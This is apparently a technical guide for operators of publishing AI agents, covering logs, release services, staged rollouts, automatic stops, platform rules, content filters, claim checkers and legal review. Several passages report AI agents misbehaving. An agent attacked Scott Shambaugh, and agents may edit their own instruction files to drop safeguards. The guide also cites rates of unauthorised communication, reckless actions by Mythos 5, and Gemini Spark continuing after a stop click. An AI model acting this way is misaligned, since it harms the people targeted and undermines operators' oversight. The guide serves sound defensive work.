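For each item, the log should record the final text and picture, the destination, the time, the model version, the version of the instructions, the result of every check and the approver's name. It should also include the site's identifier for the post, which the operator will need to delete the post quickly.

Sources are the hardest part to record, because an agent can repeat a claim from its memory with no trace of where it came from. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering". An agent's own list of sources is also generated text and may be wrong, so the program that runs the model should save everything the model read for that item, including its memory files. The typical Moltbook agent's 25,300 tokens come to about 100 kilobytes, so 48 runs a day would take up only about five megabytes.

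The agent must not be able to edit the log. The operator can then have a program compare the public account with the log every few minutes. If a post appears on the account but not in the log, somebody or something has found another way to publish.

### Why an instruction to the agent is not enough

MJ Rathbun's rule against being "an asshole" did not prevent the attack on Scott Shambaugh. A language model's output depends on such a rule together with everything else the model reads, which in this case included "Don't stand down", and nothing outside the model enforced the rule.

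Another instruction in the agent's personality file, to tell the user about any change to the file, may have failed. The operator can't say when the line "Don't stand down" appeared. The agent may have added it without reporting it, or the operator may have overlooked the report. Zhang and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw agent can use its editing tools to change its instruction files, including the personality file, during a session. The agent could therefore remove an instruction to ask before posting.

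OpenAI has measured how much instructions reduce the number of bad actions. It gives its agents a "confirmation policy" that lists when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before sending certain messages. It tested four models in simulated workplaces, with and without the policy. The table shows how often each model communicated with outsiders without authorisation.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
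|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.4% |

OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so everyday rates should be lower. The policy roughly halved the rate for Luna and cut it by about a third for Sol. Switching to Astra lowered the rate much more than adding the policy did, but neither brought it to zero, so an operator should both write the instruction and withhold the credential.

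### Which agent products ask before posting

Commercial agents differ in whether they require permission for public posts. Google's *The new era of browsing* describes an auto browse feature designed to pause for confirmation before tasks such as posting on social media. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* is more cautious. It states that the agent "aims to ask" before sending communications or submitting web forms, that Google does not guarantee the safeguards will work, and that the user is responsible for what the agent does. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

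Whether ChatGPT asks before acting through an app depends on the user's settings, which range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The loosest setting is available only for some individual apps and accounts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sending a message or comment as an example of an action that may need extra review.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the strictest, the user approves a plan that names the websites and the approach. Claude can then act within the plan but still asks before certain sensitive steps. In the middle mode, Claude checks its own actions for safety and blocks some of them. In the third, "Skip all approvals", Claude acts without pausing for approval or automatic checks. A few restrictions, including bans on purchases and account creation, apply in every mode, but they don't cover public posting.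 A user in the third mode can therefore let Claude publish without reviewing the post first.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the three GPT-5.6 models scored 0.98 to 0.99 on asking for confirmation before high-stakes communication, and 0.93 to 0.94 on confirmations in general. If an agent publishing 48 posts a day failed at the same rates, it would fail to ask for confirmation about once every two days at a score of 0.99, and more than three times a day at 0.93.

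Sol scored 0.99 on high-stakes communication in an evaluation of whether the model asks when its policy plainly requires it to. In later tests, which were built to make permission unclear, its rate of unauthorised communication was 8.4%. A publishing agent will face both kinds of situation. Anthropic's models can also overstep. The company reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

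Agents that run for weeks also have to keep track of permissions that change while they work. OpenAI tested this on dots, its always-on personal agents. When a user explicitly changed a permission partway through a task, the agents respected the change in all 17 cases, although with so few cases the true failure rate could be as high as about 16%. When agents had to infer permissions across a series of tasks, the share of runs with moderate violations rose from 8.6% with five tasks in between to 19.7% with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations. A release service avoids this weakness because its list of permissions stays the same however many tasks the agent has done.

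### Releasing changes in stages

If an agent's licence lapses with every change, each change needs a trial of its own, including changes to the agent's tools and to the code around the model. Four stages are enough for most agents:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same recorded inputs without publishing anything.
2. Let the new version handle a small share of real posts.
3. Compare the two versions on held drafts, complaints and corrections.
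4. Widen the share in steps, and keep the old version ready to restore.

OpenAI used the first stage before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used a program to label replies that broke its content rules. It did the same with the old model so that quirks of the simulation would affect both models equally. The simulation predicted that the share of replies with disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. Simulated rates for the old model typically differed from real ones by a factor of 1.2.

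Few operators could detect such a small change. An operator would need about 235,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of telling 0.07% from 0.05% at the usual 5% significance level. Gross failures are much easier to find. If a change makes one reply in 50 unacceptable, a test on 300 recorded threads will include at least one bad reply more than 99% of the time. A person still has to recognise it, and the recordings have to include the hostile threads that provoke it.

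The second stage needs enough traffic to be informative. At five posts a minute, a 1% share gives the new version only three posts an hour, so 10% is a better start. If an agent posts 48 times a day, the operator can run the new version alongside the old one for a week without publishing the new version's output, which produces 336 drafts to review.

The first stage would probably have caught the Grok update of July 2025. Engadget describes experiments that reproduced the behaviour afterwards, so xAI could presumably have reproduced it before release, using a test set that included some extremist threads. Releasing the update to 10% of replies would have cut the number affected by about nine-tenths, even if nobody had noticed the problem any sooner. The update also went live late at night, and changes are safer to release when somebody is there to watch.

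A simpler safeguard might have stopped the update before any reply was published, even if nobody had reviewed the code that restored the old lines. The release service can require a hash of the complete instructions the model received and refuse any draft whose hash doesn't match an approved version. Parts that change with every post, such as the user's message, must be left out of the hash.

Recorded tests miss problems that arise after the recording. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's account of another fault from the same month. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" story about itself. A test with search results saved in June could not have revealed this. Operators whose agents search the web should therefore repeat some tests regularly with live searches, even when they have changed nothing. xAI fixed the fault by adjusting the instructions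 and published the details on GitHub. Publishing a change lets outsiders examine it but doesn't replace testing it first.

### Limits and automatic stops

A series of posts can cause harm even when each post would pass review. Ten polite posts a day about the same private person can amount to harassment, and a reviewer who sees one draft at a time may never notice. The release service can count posts about the same person. It can also end long exchanges, which is useful because xAI found that the July update made Grok reinforce the leanings users brought into a thread.

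The limits below are illustrative starting points for an agent that publishes about 50 items a day.

| What the service counts | Example limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per hour | 10 | Holds further posts |
| Posts naming the same private person | 1 a day | Sends the next one to a reviewer |
| Replies in one conversation | 1 per user message, 3 in all | Stops replying there |
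| Drafts held by checks | 6 in a batch of 100 | Stops all output |
| Complaints from different users | 3 in an hour | Stops all output |
| Drafts from an unapproved model or instructions | 1 | Stops all output |
| Posts on the account but not in the log | 1 | Stops all output and revokes the credential |

The last four are automatic stops. An operator can work out in advance how often such a stop will trigger by accident. Suppose the checks normally hold 1% of drafts, and the stop triggers when they hold six or more in a batch of 100. The chance of that happening by accident is about one in 1,900 per batch. An operator publishing 50 drafts a day would see one false stop in roughly ten years, but one publishing five drafts a minute would see one every 26 days. The busier operator might accept that or raise the limit.

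If a faulty update raised the share of held drafts to 20%, the sixth held draft would arrive after about 30 drafts, or six minutes at five drafts a minute. Counting held drafts detects only errors that the checks can recognise, so the operator also needs to count complaints.

The largest number of items an agent can release before it stops is:

rate × (time to notice + time to act)

The rate should be the highest the release service allows, because a faulty agent may post much faster than usual. The table assumes that stopping the agent takes five minutes once somebody notices the problem. The 16-hour column matches how long Grok's July update was live.

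| Highest rate | Noticed in 10 minutes | Noticed in 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 posts a minute | 75 | 4,825 |
| 10 posts an hour | 3 | 161 |

Faster detection helps most, but the cap works even when nobody is watching. Acting slowly after detection can also do harm. xAI took three hours or more to stop the bad replies after noticing them. At five posts a minute, a delay that long would mean at least 900 more posts.

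### The stop switch

A stop switch should act on the release service and not depend on the agent's cooperation. One action should stop all releases, cancel posts scheduled on the platform and revoke the credential. The operator can then shut down the agent and its scheduled jobs without hurrying. If the release service fails, it should publish nothing until somebody restarts it.

Operators should find out what an existing stop button does. Google's Gemini Spark agent can use the browser on a person's computer. According to Google, if the user clicks "Stop" in the browser's side panel, the agent tries to work out how to continue, possibly with a remote browser or another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user must click a different "Stop" button in Spark's text box. Someone who clicked the first button in an emergency could reasonably believe the agent had stopped.

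Somebody must also be available to use the switch. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal Astra agents pages people who can halt the work. A small operator can name one person and a deputy, give both authority to stop the agent without asking anyone, and publish an address for urgent complaints. Both should practise stopping the agent at least once and time it, since the result is the "time to act" in the formula. The agent should not post at night if nobody is on call then. Restarting should take longer than stopping because the operator needs to find the cause first.

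### What platforms require of automated accounts

X has some of the most detailed requirements. Operators must label the account, say who runs it, honour opt-outs and get written approval for AI replies. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, also limit a bot to one reply per interaction and bar automated accounts from liking posts, posting about trending topics or publishing near-identical posts across several accounts. X also recommends filtering replies for sensitive language in users' names and posts. The release service can enforce most of this by keeping a list of people who have opted out and refusing a second reply.

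X also forbids operators to automate its website with scripts and may permanently suspend accounts that do. An agent that posts through a browser therefore puts the account at risk, while a release service that uses X's official API complies with this rule. A service that posts through other people's accounts must get their consent again when its purpose or functions change substantially. Account holders remain responsible for what connected applications do.

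Written approval may not protect an operator if X changes its attitude to automated replies. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that in July X removed accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, argued that using software to engage with users, with no human involved, goes against the company's mission. X's published rules still permit approved reply bots, so an operator should keep a copy of the approval, but it should not rely on X as its only outlet.

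Other platforms have focused on limiting how many people see AI-generated material. Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, lists LinkedIn, Snapchat, YouTube, TikTok, Meta, Google and Reddit as platforms that recently moved to limit, label or demote content made entirely by AI. LinkedIn added a button on 30 July for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop", and two days later Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed. Having a person approve each item may not be enough to avoid such measures, because an item approved without changes is still made entirely by AI.

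## Automated checks and how much they catch

A release service can hold a bad draft only if a check detects it. When an agent publishes more than its operator can read, programs have to do most of the checking. A program's miss rate is the share of bad drafts it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of good drafts it stops. Vendors often quote a single accuracy figure instead, which can hide the fact that a filter stops nearly everything or nearly nothing.

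### Word and pattern lists

The simplest check holds any draft that contains a listed word or fits a pattern, such as the digits of a payment card. It adds almost no delay, and the operator can always see why it stopped something. But most alarming words have innocent uses. *EGS* (2026) describes a list for educational chatbots. The list's developers gave each candidate word a risk score, started from the top 5% and had experts refine the result to 350 terms. "Hate speech" and "commit crimes" scored as high risks, although students ask what hate speech is and what happens to teenagers who commit crimes.

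Harmful posts can also consist of ordinary words. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, found no profanity in 89.8% of the hateful messages the filter missed. On one test set, nearly 73% of the harmless messages the filter blocked contained profanity. Word lists also cover few subjects. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three newer safety models on 257,210 sentences that had passed a set of filters, including a word list. Each model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 sentences as unsafe, often for reasons outside the filters' scope, such as privacy or politics. Some of those flags were presumably wrong.

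A word list is therefore better used to flag drafts for further review than to block them. For example, a draft containing the word "arrested" should go to a slower check or a person instead of being blocked automatically.

### Classifiers and models that apply a written policy

To build a classifier, a developer labels thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and trains a program to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the program is trained on the labels without the policy behind them, so changing the policy means training it again. Many current classifiers are "guard models", language models with extra training for this task. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, estimates the probability that content breaks a stated rule. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes a test that counted anything above 0.5 as a violation. Lowering that threshold catches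 more violations but also blocks more acceptable posts.

Alternatively, a general language model can read the operator's policy and check each draft against it, so the operator can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way and also output their reasoning. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that its models can be slow.

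The most useful test for an operator uses ordinary posts, few of which are harmful. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. Of the 1,000 chosen at random, 2.7% broke Bluesky's rules. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined seven existing test sets into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The false alarm rates below for models tested on Bluesky posts are calculated from the precision and recall that Majumdar and colleagues report.

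| Check | Test set | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | Random Bluesky posts | 88% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 with its own policy | Random Bluesky posts | 58% | about 11% |
| Llama 4 Scout with Bluesky's policy | Random Bluesky posts | 17% | about 5% |
| Gemma 4 with Bluesky's policy | Random Bluesky posts | 33% | about 2.5% |
| GPT-5.6 with Bluesky's policy | Random Bluesky posts | 42% | about 3.5% |
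| Gemini 3.5 with Bluesky's policy | Random Bluesky posts | 33% | about 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Safety-Flag | 19% | 10% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Safety-Flag | 54% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety-Flag | 8% | 85% |

The Bluesky miss rates are based on fewer than 30 bad posts. Gemini's true catch rate could be anywhere from about half to four-fifths, so its lead over GPT-5.6 may be due to chance. The gap between the language models and Bluesky's own system is too large to be due to chance.

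The poor result for Llama Guard 4 is more surprising, because Meta built it for safety work. It did worse than its baseline, the general model Llama 4 Scout, even when given Bluesky's policy. Meta had trained it on a fixed list of harms that differs from Bluesky's. Hu found a similar problem with older guard models, which raised fewer false alarms than general models of the time but often missed harms outside their scope. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four kinds of harm, missed half of the harmful items.

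A filter's accuracy also depends on language and subject matter. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that multilingual guard models wrongly flagged 16–17% of harmless prompts in Polish. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction that allows for risk, and a general guard model may not recognise that hiding one could deceive investors. An operator should test a filter on the agent's own language and topics before trusting any published rate.

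The results also depend heavily on how the operator writes the policy. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to a bare list of forbidden categories, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and became more accurate. But *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor wording changes can alter decisions about the same content. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", and in four of 12 combinations of model and test set, the model went from mostly over-flagging to mostly under-flagging, or the reverse. Operators therefore need to test changes to the policy as well as changes to the agent's instructions.

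Automated checks are rarely too slow for written posts. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 29 milliseconds per check for Llama Guard 3, 62 for Llama Guard 4, and 792 for a guard model that reasons before it answers. Gemma 4 checked about 49 Bluesky posts with images per minute, or one every 1.2 seconds. Streamed speech leaves far less time for checks. Cost may be a bigger obstacle. Running Gemini over the 4,000 posts cost $26 to $49, about one cent per post. At that rate, 100,000 posts a day would cost roughly $650 to $1,200 a day. OpenAI reduces such costs by using a small, fast classifier to pick out content that needs a closer look, and a slower reasoning model examines only that content. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

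### Comparing claims with sources

Unlike these filters, a claim checker tests whether a post is true. It splits the draft into factual claims, finds evidence for each, and judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

Language models can now split text into claims well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. One claim misstated the text, and the model had missed three claims. Methods differ mainly in what they treat as a claim. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) explains that FActScore, an early method, suits only biographies. SAFE rewrites vague references and drops irrelevant claims, but this loses some claims that need checking. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them.

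Finding the evidence is harder. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine systems on four sets of claims in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* When they replaced the evidence a system had found with evidence chosen by people, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. The system that did best on expert-written scientific claims scored 0.70 out of 1 on them, but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media.

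An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by recording everything the agent read in the release service's log. The checker can then compare the draft with that material instead of searching the web. For a river-level bot, it would compare the draft with the gauge reading. This won't help when the source itself is wrong, as with the phantom earthquakes of March 2026.

The comparison step also introduces errors. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) changed a number in each of a set of true statements, then had three small language models vote on the originals and the altered versions.

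| Checker | Test set | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | Scientific claims with passages | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Scientific claims with passages | 8% | 54% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | Scientific claims with passages | 3% | 75% |
| Three small models without a source | Statements with a changed number | 43% | 42% |
| The same three models with a trusted source | Statements with a changed number | 0% | 0% |

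The first three checkers differ mostly in strictness. Goo and colleagues found that the three separated good claims from bad about equally well when set to the same catch rate. At their usual settings, though, five checkers' estimates of the share of unsupported citations in the same AI-written answers ranged from 3% to 18%. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports a similar result for Reddit Answers, a search feature with machine-written answers. One checker flagged 28.8% of its claims as unsupported and another flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. An operator told that an agent's posts are "97% supported" should ask which checker produced the figure, and at what setting.

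The perfect score in the last row is a best case, because each source directly contradicted the altered number. When Zhou and Lin used a crude keyword search to find evidence for scientific claims, the panel still accepted only about 2% of false claims, down from 21%, but it also accepted only about 30% of true ones, down from 60%. Such a strict check may suit an agent that loses little by staying silent.

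Claim checking can also be slow. The 2025 fact-checking contest that produced two of the systems Usmanova and colleagues tested allowed up to a minute per claim. That delay is acceptable for a noon bulletin, but a reply with five claims might arrive several minutes late. Claim checking alone is also not enough to screen for defamation, because a sentence can match its source and still defame the person it names.

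### Checks on form

Some reviews check only whether a post is presentable. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated towns in which AI agents voted, traded and wrote public blog posts for 15 days. A "Blog Review Agent" checks each post's quality and length, and whether it has an image. In one town, two agents published a warm welcome letter to a new member who never came into existence. Those criteria give no reason to reject such a letter, but a check against the list of residents would have caught the error.

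To count deceptions, the researchers used a different check. A language model flagged suspicious statements, and the researchers then compared each one with the simulation's records. If an agent said it had no credits left, for instance, they could look up its balance. They counted only the cases that the records confirmed, because the model's flags were unreliable by themselves.

Form checks are worth having because they catch empty posts and broken images, which embarrass the operator. But neither form checks nor tone filters can replace fact-checking, because language models write fluently whether or not the content is true. A calm, well-organised article about an earthquake that never happened would pass both.

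### Image checks

Nudity is the easiest of the three things an image check might look for. Bluesky already labels nudity and pornography automatically, and Majumdar and colleagues found that general models often agree about whether an adult image needs a label but disagree about which one. An operator who blocks both categories can ignore that disagreement. Borderline images may still need human review. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that human reviewers were more accurate than the models of the time at judging whether content was safe for advertisers, particularly in complex cases.

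Bluesky's labels don't record whether a picture shows a real person or a child, so the test gives no miss rate for either. Software can recognise famous faces, but most victims of the Grok images were presumably not famous. The release service can record whether the agent started from somebody's photograph, which gives the operator better evidence than the finished picture does. A rule that holds every edit of a photograph showing a person would need no face recognition, but it would also stop many harmless edits.

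Even people find apparent age hard to judge, and in many countries it is illegal to possess the images needed for a direct test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate relied on people for the final age check when it studied the Grok images. The safer rule for a publishing agent is to block any sexual image in which someone might be underage and accept the false alarms.

### What happens when bad posts are rare

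Suppose one or more agents publish a total of 100,000 posts a day, of which 0.1% are bad. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of the bad posts and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones. That is better than any result on random Bluesky posts in the table above.

| | Held | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad posts | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 good posts | 1,998 | 97,902 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 |

Only 4.3% of the held posts are bad, because good posts so outnumber bad ones that 2% of the good posts is more than 90% of the bad ones. A reviewer would see about 22 harmless posts for each bad one. At 30 seconds a post, the queue would take 17.4 hours a day, more than two people's full-time work. If the operator skipped human review and blocked every flagged post, the agent would lose nearly 2,000 good posts a day.

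A filter's results on one platform can be misleading for another where bad posts are rarer. On Bluesky, 55% of the posts Gemini 3.5 flagged were bad. If only 0.1% of posts were bad, and the miss and false alarm rates stayed the same, that share would fall below 5%.

Halving the false alarm rate to 1% would cut the queue to 1,089 posts, but the same ten bad posts would still go out. The smaller queue is worthwhile if those ten are clumsy jokes, but if they accuse people of crimes, the operator should make the filter stricter instead. For example, a setting that catches 99% of bad posts but stops 10% of good ones would let one bad post out each day and increase the queue to 10,089.

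Hu gives a formula for comparing such settings:

cost per post = (1 − *π*) × false alarm rate + *π* × *λ* × miss rate

Here *π* is the share of posts that are bad, and *λ* is the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one miss. In this example, the stricter setting is better if *λ* is above about 890. A weather bot's mistake would rarely do as much harm as 890 false alarms, but a false accusation could easily do more. An operator who knows what the ten posts have in common can do even better by holding every post of that kind, regardless of its filter score.

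Another approach is to have people review the posts on which the filter is least confident. When Hu set aside the least confident half of one model's decisions, the error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. OLMo 2 still had an error rate of 24.7% on the remaining decisions, because it was often wrong with high confidence.

### Errors that the writer and the checker share

A second filter looks like the obvious way to catch the ten. How much it helps depends on whether the two filters fail on the same posts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two checkers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

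both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The correlation *ρ* is zero if the checkers' errors are independent, and one if two checkers with equal miss rates always fail together. The table shows the formula's results for two filters with the rates used above, on the assumption that their false alarms have the same correlation as their misses.

| Rule | Good posts held | Bad posts released |
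|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1,998 | 10 |
| Hold if either objects, independent errors | 3,956 | 1 |
| Hold if either objects, correlation of 0.3 | 3,369 | 3.7 |
| Hold only if both object, independent errors | 40 | 19 |
| Hold only if both object, correlation of 0.3 | 627 | 16.3 |

When the two filters' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the second filter is still useful, but it leaves nearly four times as many bad posts as it would if the misses were independent. Holding a post only when both filters flag it shortens the review queue but lets more bad posts through, so this rule suits only agents whose errors do little harm.

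Common advice is to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when they used one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity. In the example, this would cut the bad posts released from 4.2 a day to 3.3. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes would.

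If an agent and its checker both learned the same false fact, the agent will write it and the checker will pass it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as judge also tended to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. Changing the type of checker may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised judge.

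Changing what the checker reads helps far more. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models sources, the share of false numbers the models accepted fell from 43% to zero. But the share of self-contradictory false claims they accepted rose from about 1% to 14%, probably because they had been asked only whether each claim fitted the source. An operator should therefore ask the checker both whether the draft matches its sources and whether it makes sense.

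### Hostile input

Hostile text that misleads the agent can also mislead a checker that reads it. The simplest defence is to show the checker only the finished draft and the policy. This makes the checker somewhat less accurate on replies, whose meaning depends on the post they answer. For replies, the operator can run one check with the conversation and one without, and hold the draft if either check flags it. Both checks will still read any hostile text that the draft repeats from a user, so it is useful to add a word list or a plain classifier, neither of which can follow instructions.

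The release service should accept only a fixed set of verdicts from a checker and hold the draft if it gets anything else. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) reports that some models ran past a 10,000-token limit without giving a verdict. In other cases, the model provider's own safety filter blocked the post being checked. The researchers counted blocked posts as harmful, and operators should treat blocked drafts the same way.

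### Measuring a filter in use

Published rates help an operator choose a filter but don't show how it performs on a particular agent's posts. The operator can measure this by planting known bad drafts among the real ones and counting how many the filter holds. The release service has to mark the planted drafts so that it discards any that pass. If the filter holds 90 out of 100, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%.

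Planted drafts can also help set the threshold. Goo and colleagues describe a method that needs only a set of unsupported claims labelled by people. With 99 such claims, an operator who wants to catch at least 90% ranks them by support score, lowest first, and flags every future claim that scores no higher than the 90th. The method guarantees that catch rate on average if future unsupported claims resemble the labelled ones, but it doesn't limit false alarms.

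The planted errors can become less like the real ones over time. Zhou and Lin began with a panel that looked safe on one kind of false claim, then gradually replaced those claims with others. By the end, the panel accepted up to 43% of the false claims. The operator should therefore add new kinds of error to the planted set as they turn up, and repeat the test on a schedule.

Random samples of released posts can reveal errors nobody thought to plant, but they work badly when errors are rare. In the example above, where about one released post in 9,800 is bad, a sample of 1,000 would have a 10% chance of containing a bad post, and the operator would need to sample about 29,000 for a 95% chance. Bad posts were much more common on Bluesky, so 1,000 random posts were enough to reveal the platform's high miss rate.

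Targeted samples find errors faster. Majumdar and colleagues picked 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled posts Bluesky had already labelled, and judged 34.6% of them harmful. An operator can likewise search for released posts that resemble held ones. This search shows what the filter misses, but it can't be used to estimate the miss rate for all posts.

Complaints are free to collect, and readers see far more posts than any auditor. Readers can complain only about posts they know of, and some complain about accurate posts they dislike, but complaints can still show that an estimated miss rate is too low. If reviewers find 90 bad posts a day in the queue and readers report another 30 that prove to be bad, the filter is missing at least 30 out of 120, or 25%, even if the test with planted drafts gave a lower estimate.

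## Checking statements about real people before release

Filters and claim checkers can hold a post about a real person, but somebody still has to decide what to do with it. Newspapers and broadcasters use a legal read, in which a lawyer checks a draft before publication for statements the publisher could not defend. Few operators employ such a lawyer. Many journalists can't afford one either, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *A Reporter's Guide to Pre-Publication Review*, which teaches American reporters to do part of the review themselves.

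### How a media lawyer reads a draft

The lawyer needs to see the finished version. In *Prepublication/Prebroadcast Checklist*, Colón, Greiner and Fritz (2005) advise other American media lawyers to reread a story after the final edit, because editors add headlines and captions late, and to have the source documents at hand. For an agent, the finished version includes the title, any picture, and any post the agent is replying to.

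The lawyer starts by finding everyone readers could identify, including people who aren't named. The British broadcaster Channel 4 warns its producers about "jigsaw identification", in which viewers work out who somebody is by combining the details in a programme with what they already know. The Reporters Committee's example is a story about a congressman's female aide when he has only one. Members of a small group can also sue over a claim about the group. If a programme claimed that all the strikers at one football club took drugs, each striker would have a case, but a claim about some players in the Premier League covers too many people. American courts usually reject lawsuits by members of groups of about 25 or more.

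Minor characters are the easiest to miss. Erik Wemple, a *Washington Post* blogger quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, says reporters often concentrate on the main subject and forget the people around them. Colón and colleagues list the groups that sue most often, including business people, judges, doctors, teachers and entertainers, but not volunteer programmers. The list helps a publisher predict lawsuits, but an operator who reserves careful review for the people on it will neglect those who can't afford to sue.

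Next, the lawyer works out what an ordinary reader would take the draft to mean. It helps to write this down as a single sentence. English courts do much the same. When the actor Noel Clarke sued the *Guardian* over an article in which 20 women accused him of groping, harassment and bullying, a judge ruled on the article's meaning 16 months before the trial. He held that the article meant there were strong grounds to believe Clarke was a serial abuser of women, and the newspaper then had to defend that meaning.

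A draft can defame somebody without containing a false sentence, whatever the writer intended. Channel 4 gives the example of a programme that shows an innocent traveller walking through customs while the commentary discusses drug smuggling. Calling something a joke is not a defence if a reasonable viewer could take it as fact.

The lawyer then separates facts from opinions. In the United States, only a statement that asserts or implies a fact can support a libel claim. Courts there generally protect insults such as "jerk" and "loser", obvious exaggeration, and open speculation about somebody's motives. But adding "I think" doesn't turn an accusation into an opinion. A writer who says "I think the witness committed perjury" implies that there are facts to show it. An opinion is safest when the writer also states the facts behind it, so that readers can judge for themselves. In England, the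 honest-opinion defence in the *Defamation Act 2013* requires that the statement indicate its basis and that an honest person could have held the opinion on facts that existed at the time.

For each factual allegation, the lawyer asks what evidence supports it and whether the publisher could present that evidence in court. Channel 4 points out that English courts don't accept press articles as proof of what they report. An agent that draws on news sites could therefore cite five articles for an accusation and still leave its operator with no usable evidence. Colón and colleagues ask whether each source was in a position to know, whether it has a personal motive for making the claim, and whether sources that seem separate are independent. They also check legal terms, since someone the police have charged may never be convicted. Adding "allegedly" or naming whoever made the accusation first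 gives little protection, because a publisher is generally liable for repeating an accusation.

The Lenfest Institute explains in a guide for non-profit newsrooms that a press lawyer has to assume the reporter got the facts right, because a legal read is not a fact-check. This assumption is not safe for an agent, so its facts need checking before the legal read begins.

Quotations need particular care when software has written the draft. In its story about the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the news site Ars Technica quoted sentences he never wrote. According to The Shamblog, the site later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh guesses that somebody asked a chatbot to read his blog, which blocks AI programs, and the chatbot made up plausible sentences. Colón and colleagues' checklist includes a routine check of quotes against the reporter's notes or tape, which would have exposed the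 problem in minutes.

The lawyer also checks that the person accused had a fair chance to answer. Under rule 7.11 of Ofcom's broadcasting code, a programme that alleges wrongdoing should normally give those concerned "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". At Channel 4, producers send a letter that describes the significant allegations in enough detail for a proper answer and sets a reasonable deadline. The programme must then fairly reflect the substance of the answer, or tell viewers that the person declined to give one. Colón and colleagues ask whether the request went out at night, at a weekend or on a holiday, and whether it contained anything defamatory, which could matter if someone other than the subject opens it.

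### Defences and the belief behind them

The lawyer next considers which legal defence would cover each remaining allegation. In England the main defence is truth, which does not require the publisher to prove every detail. In *Noel Anthony Clarke v Guardian News & Media Ltd* (2025), the High Court rejected the allegation about one woman and parts of several others, but found the articles substantially true. The newspaper called 26 witnesses in person to establish this, which few operators could do to defend an agent's post.

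Privilege protects fair and accurate reports of certain official proceedings and documents, even if the documents turn out to be wrong. Its scope varies between US states, and some do not recognise it. The Reporters Committee advises writers to name the document they rely on, to make clear that the privilege applies.

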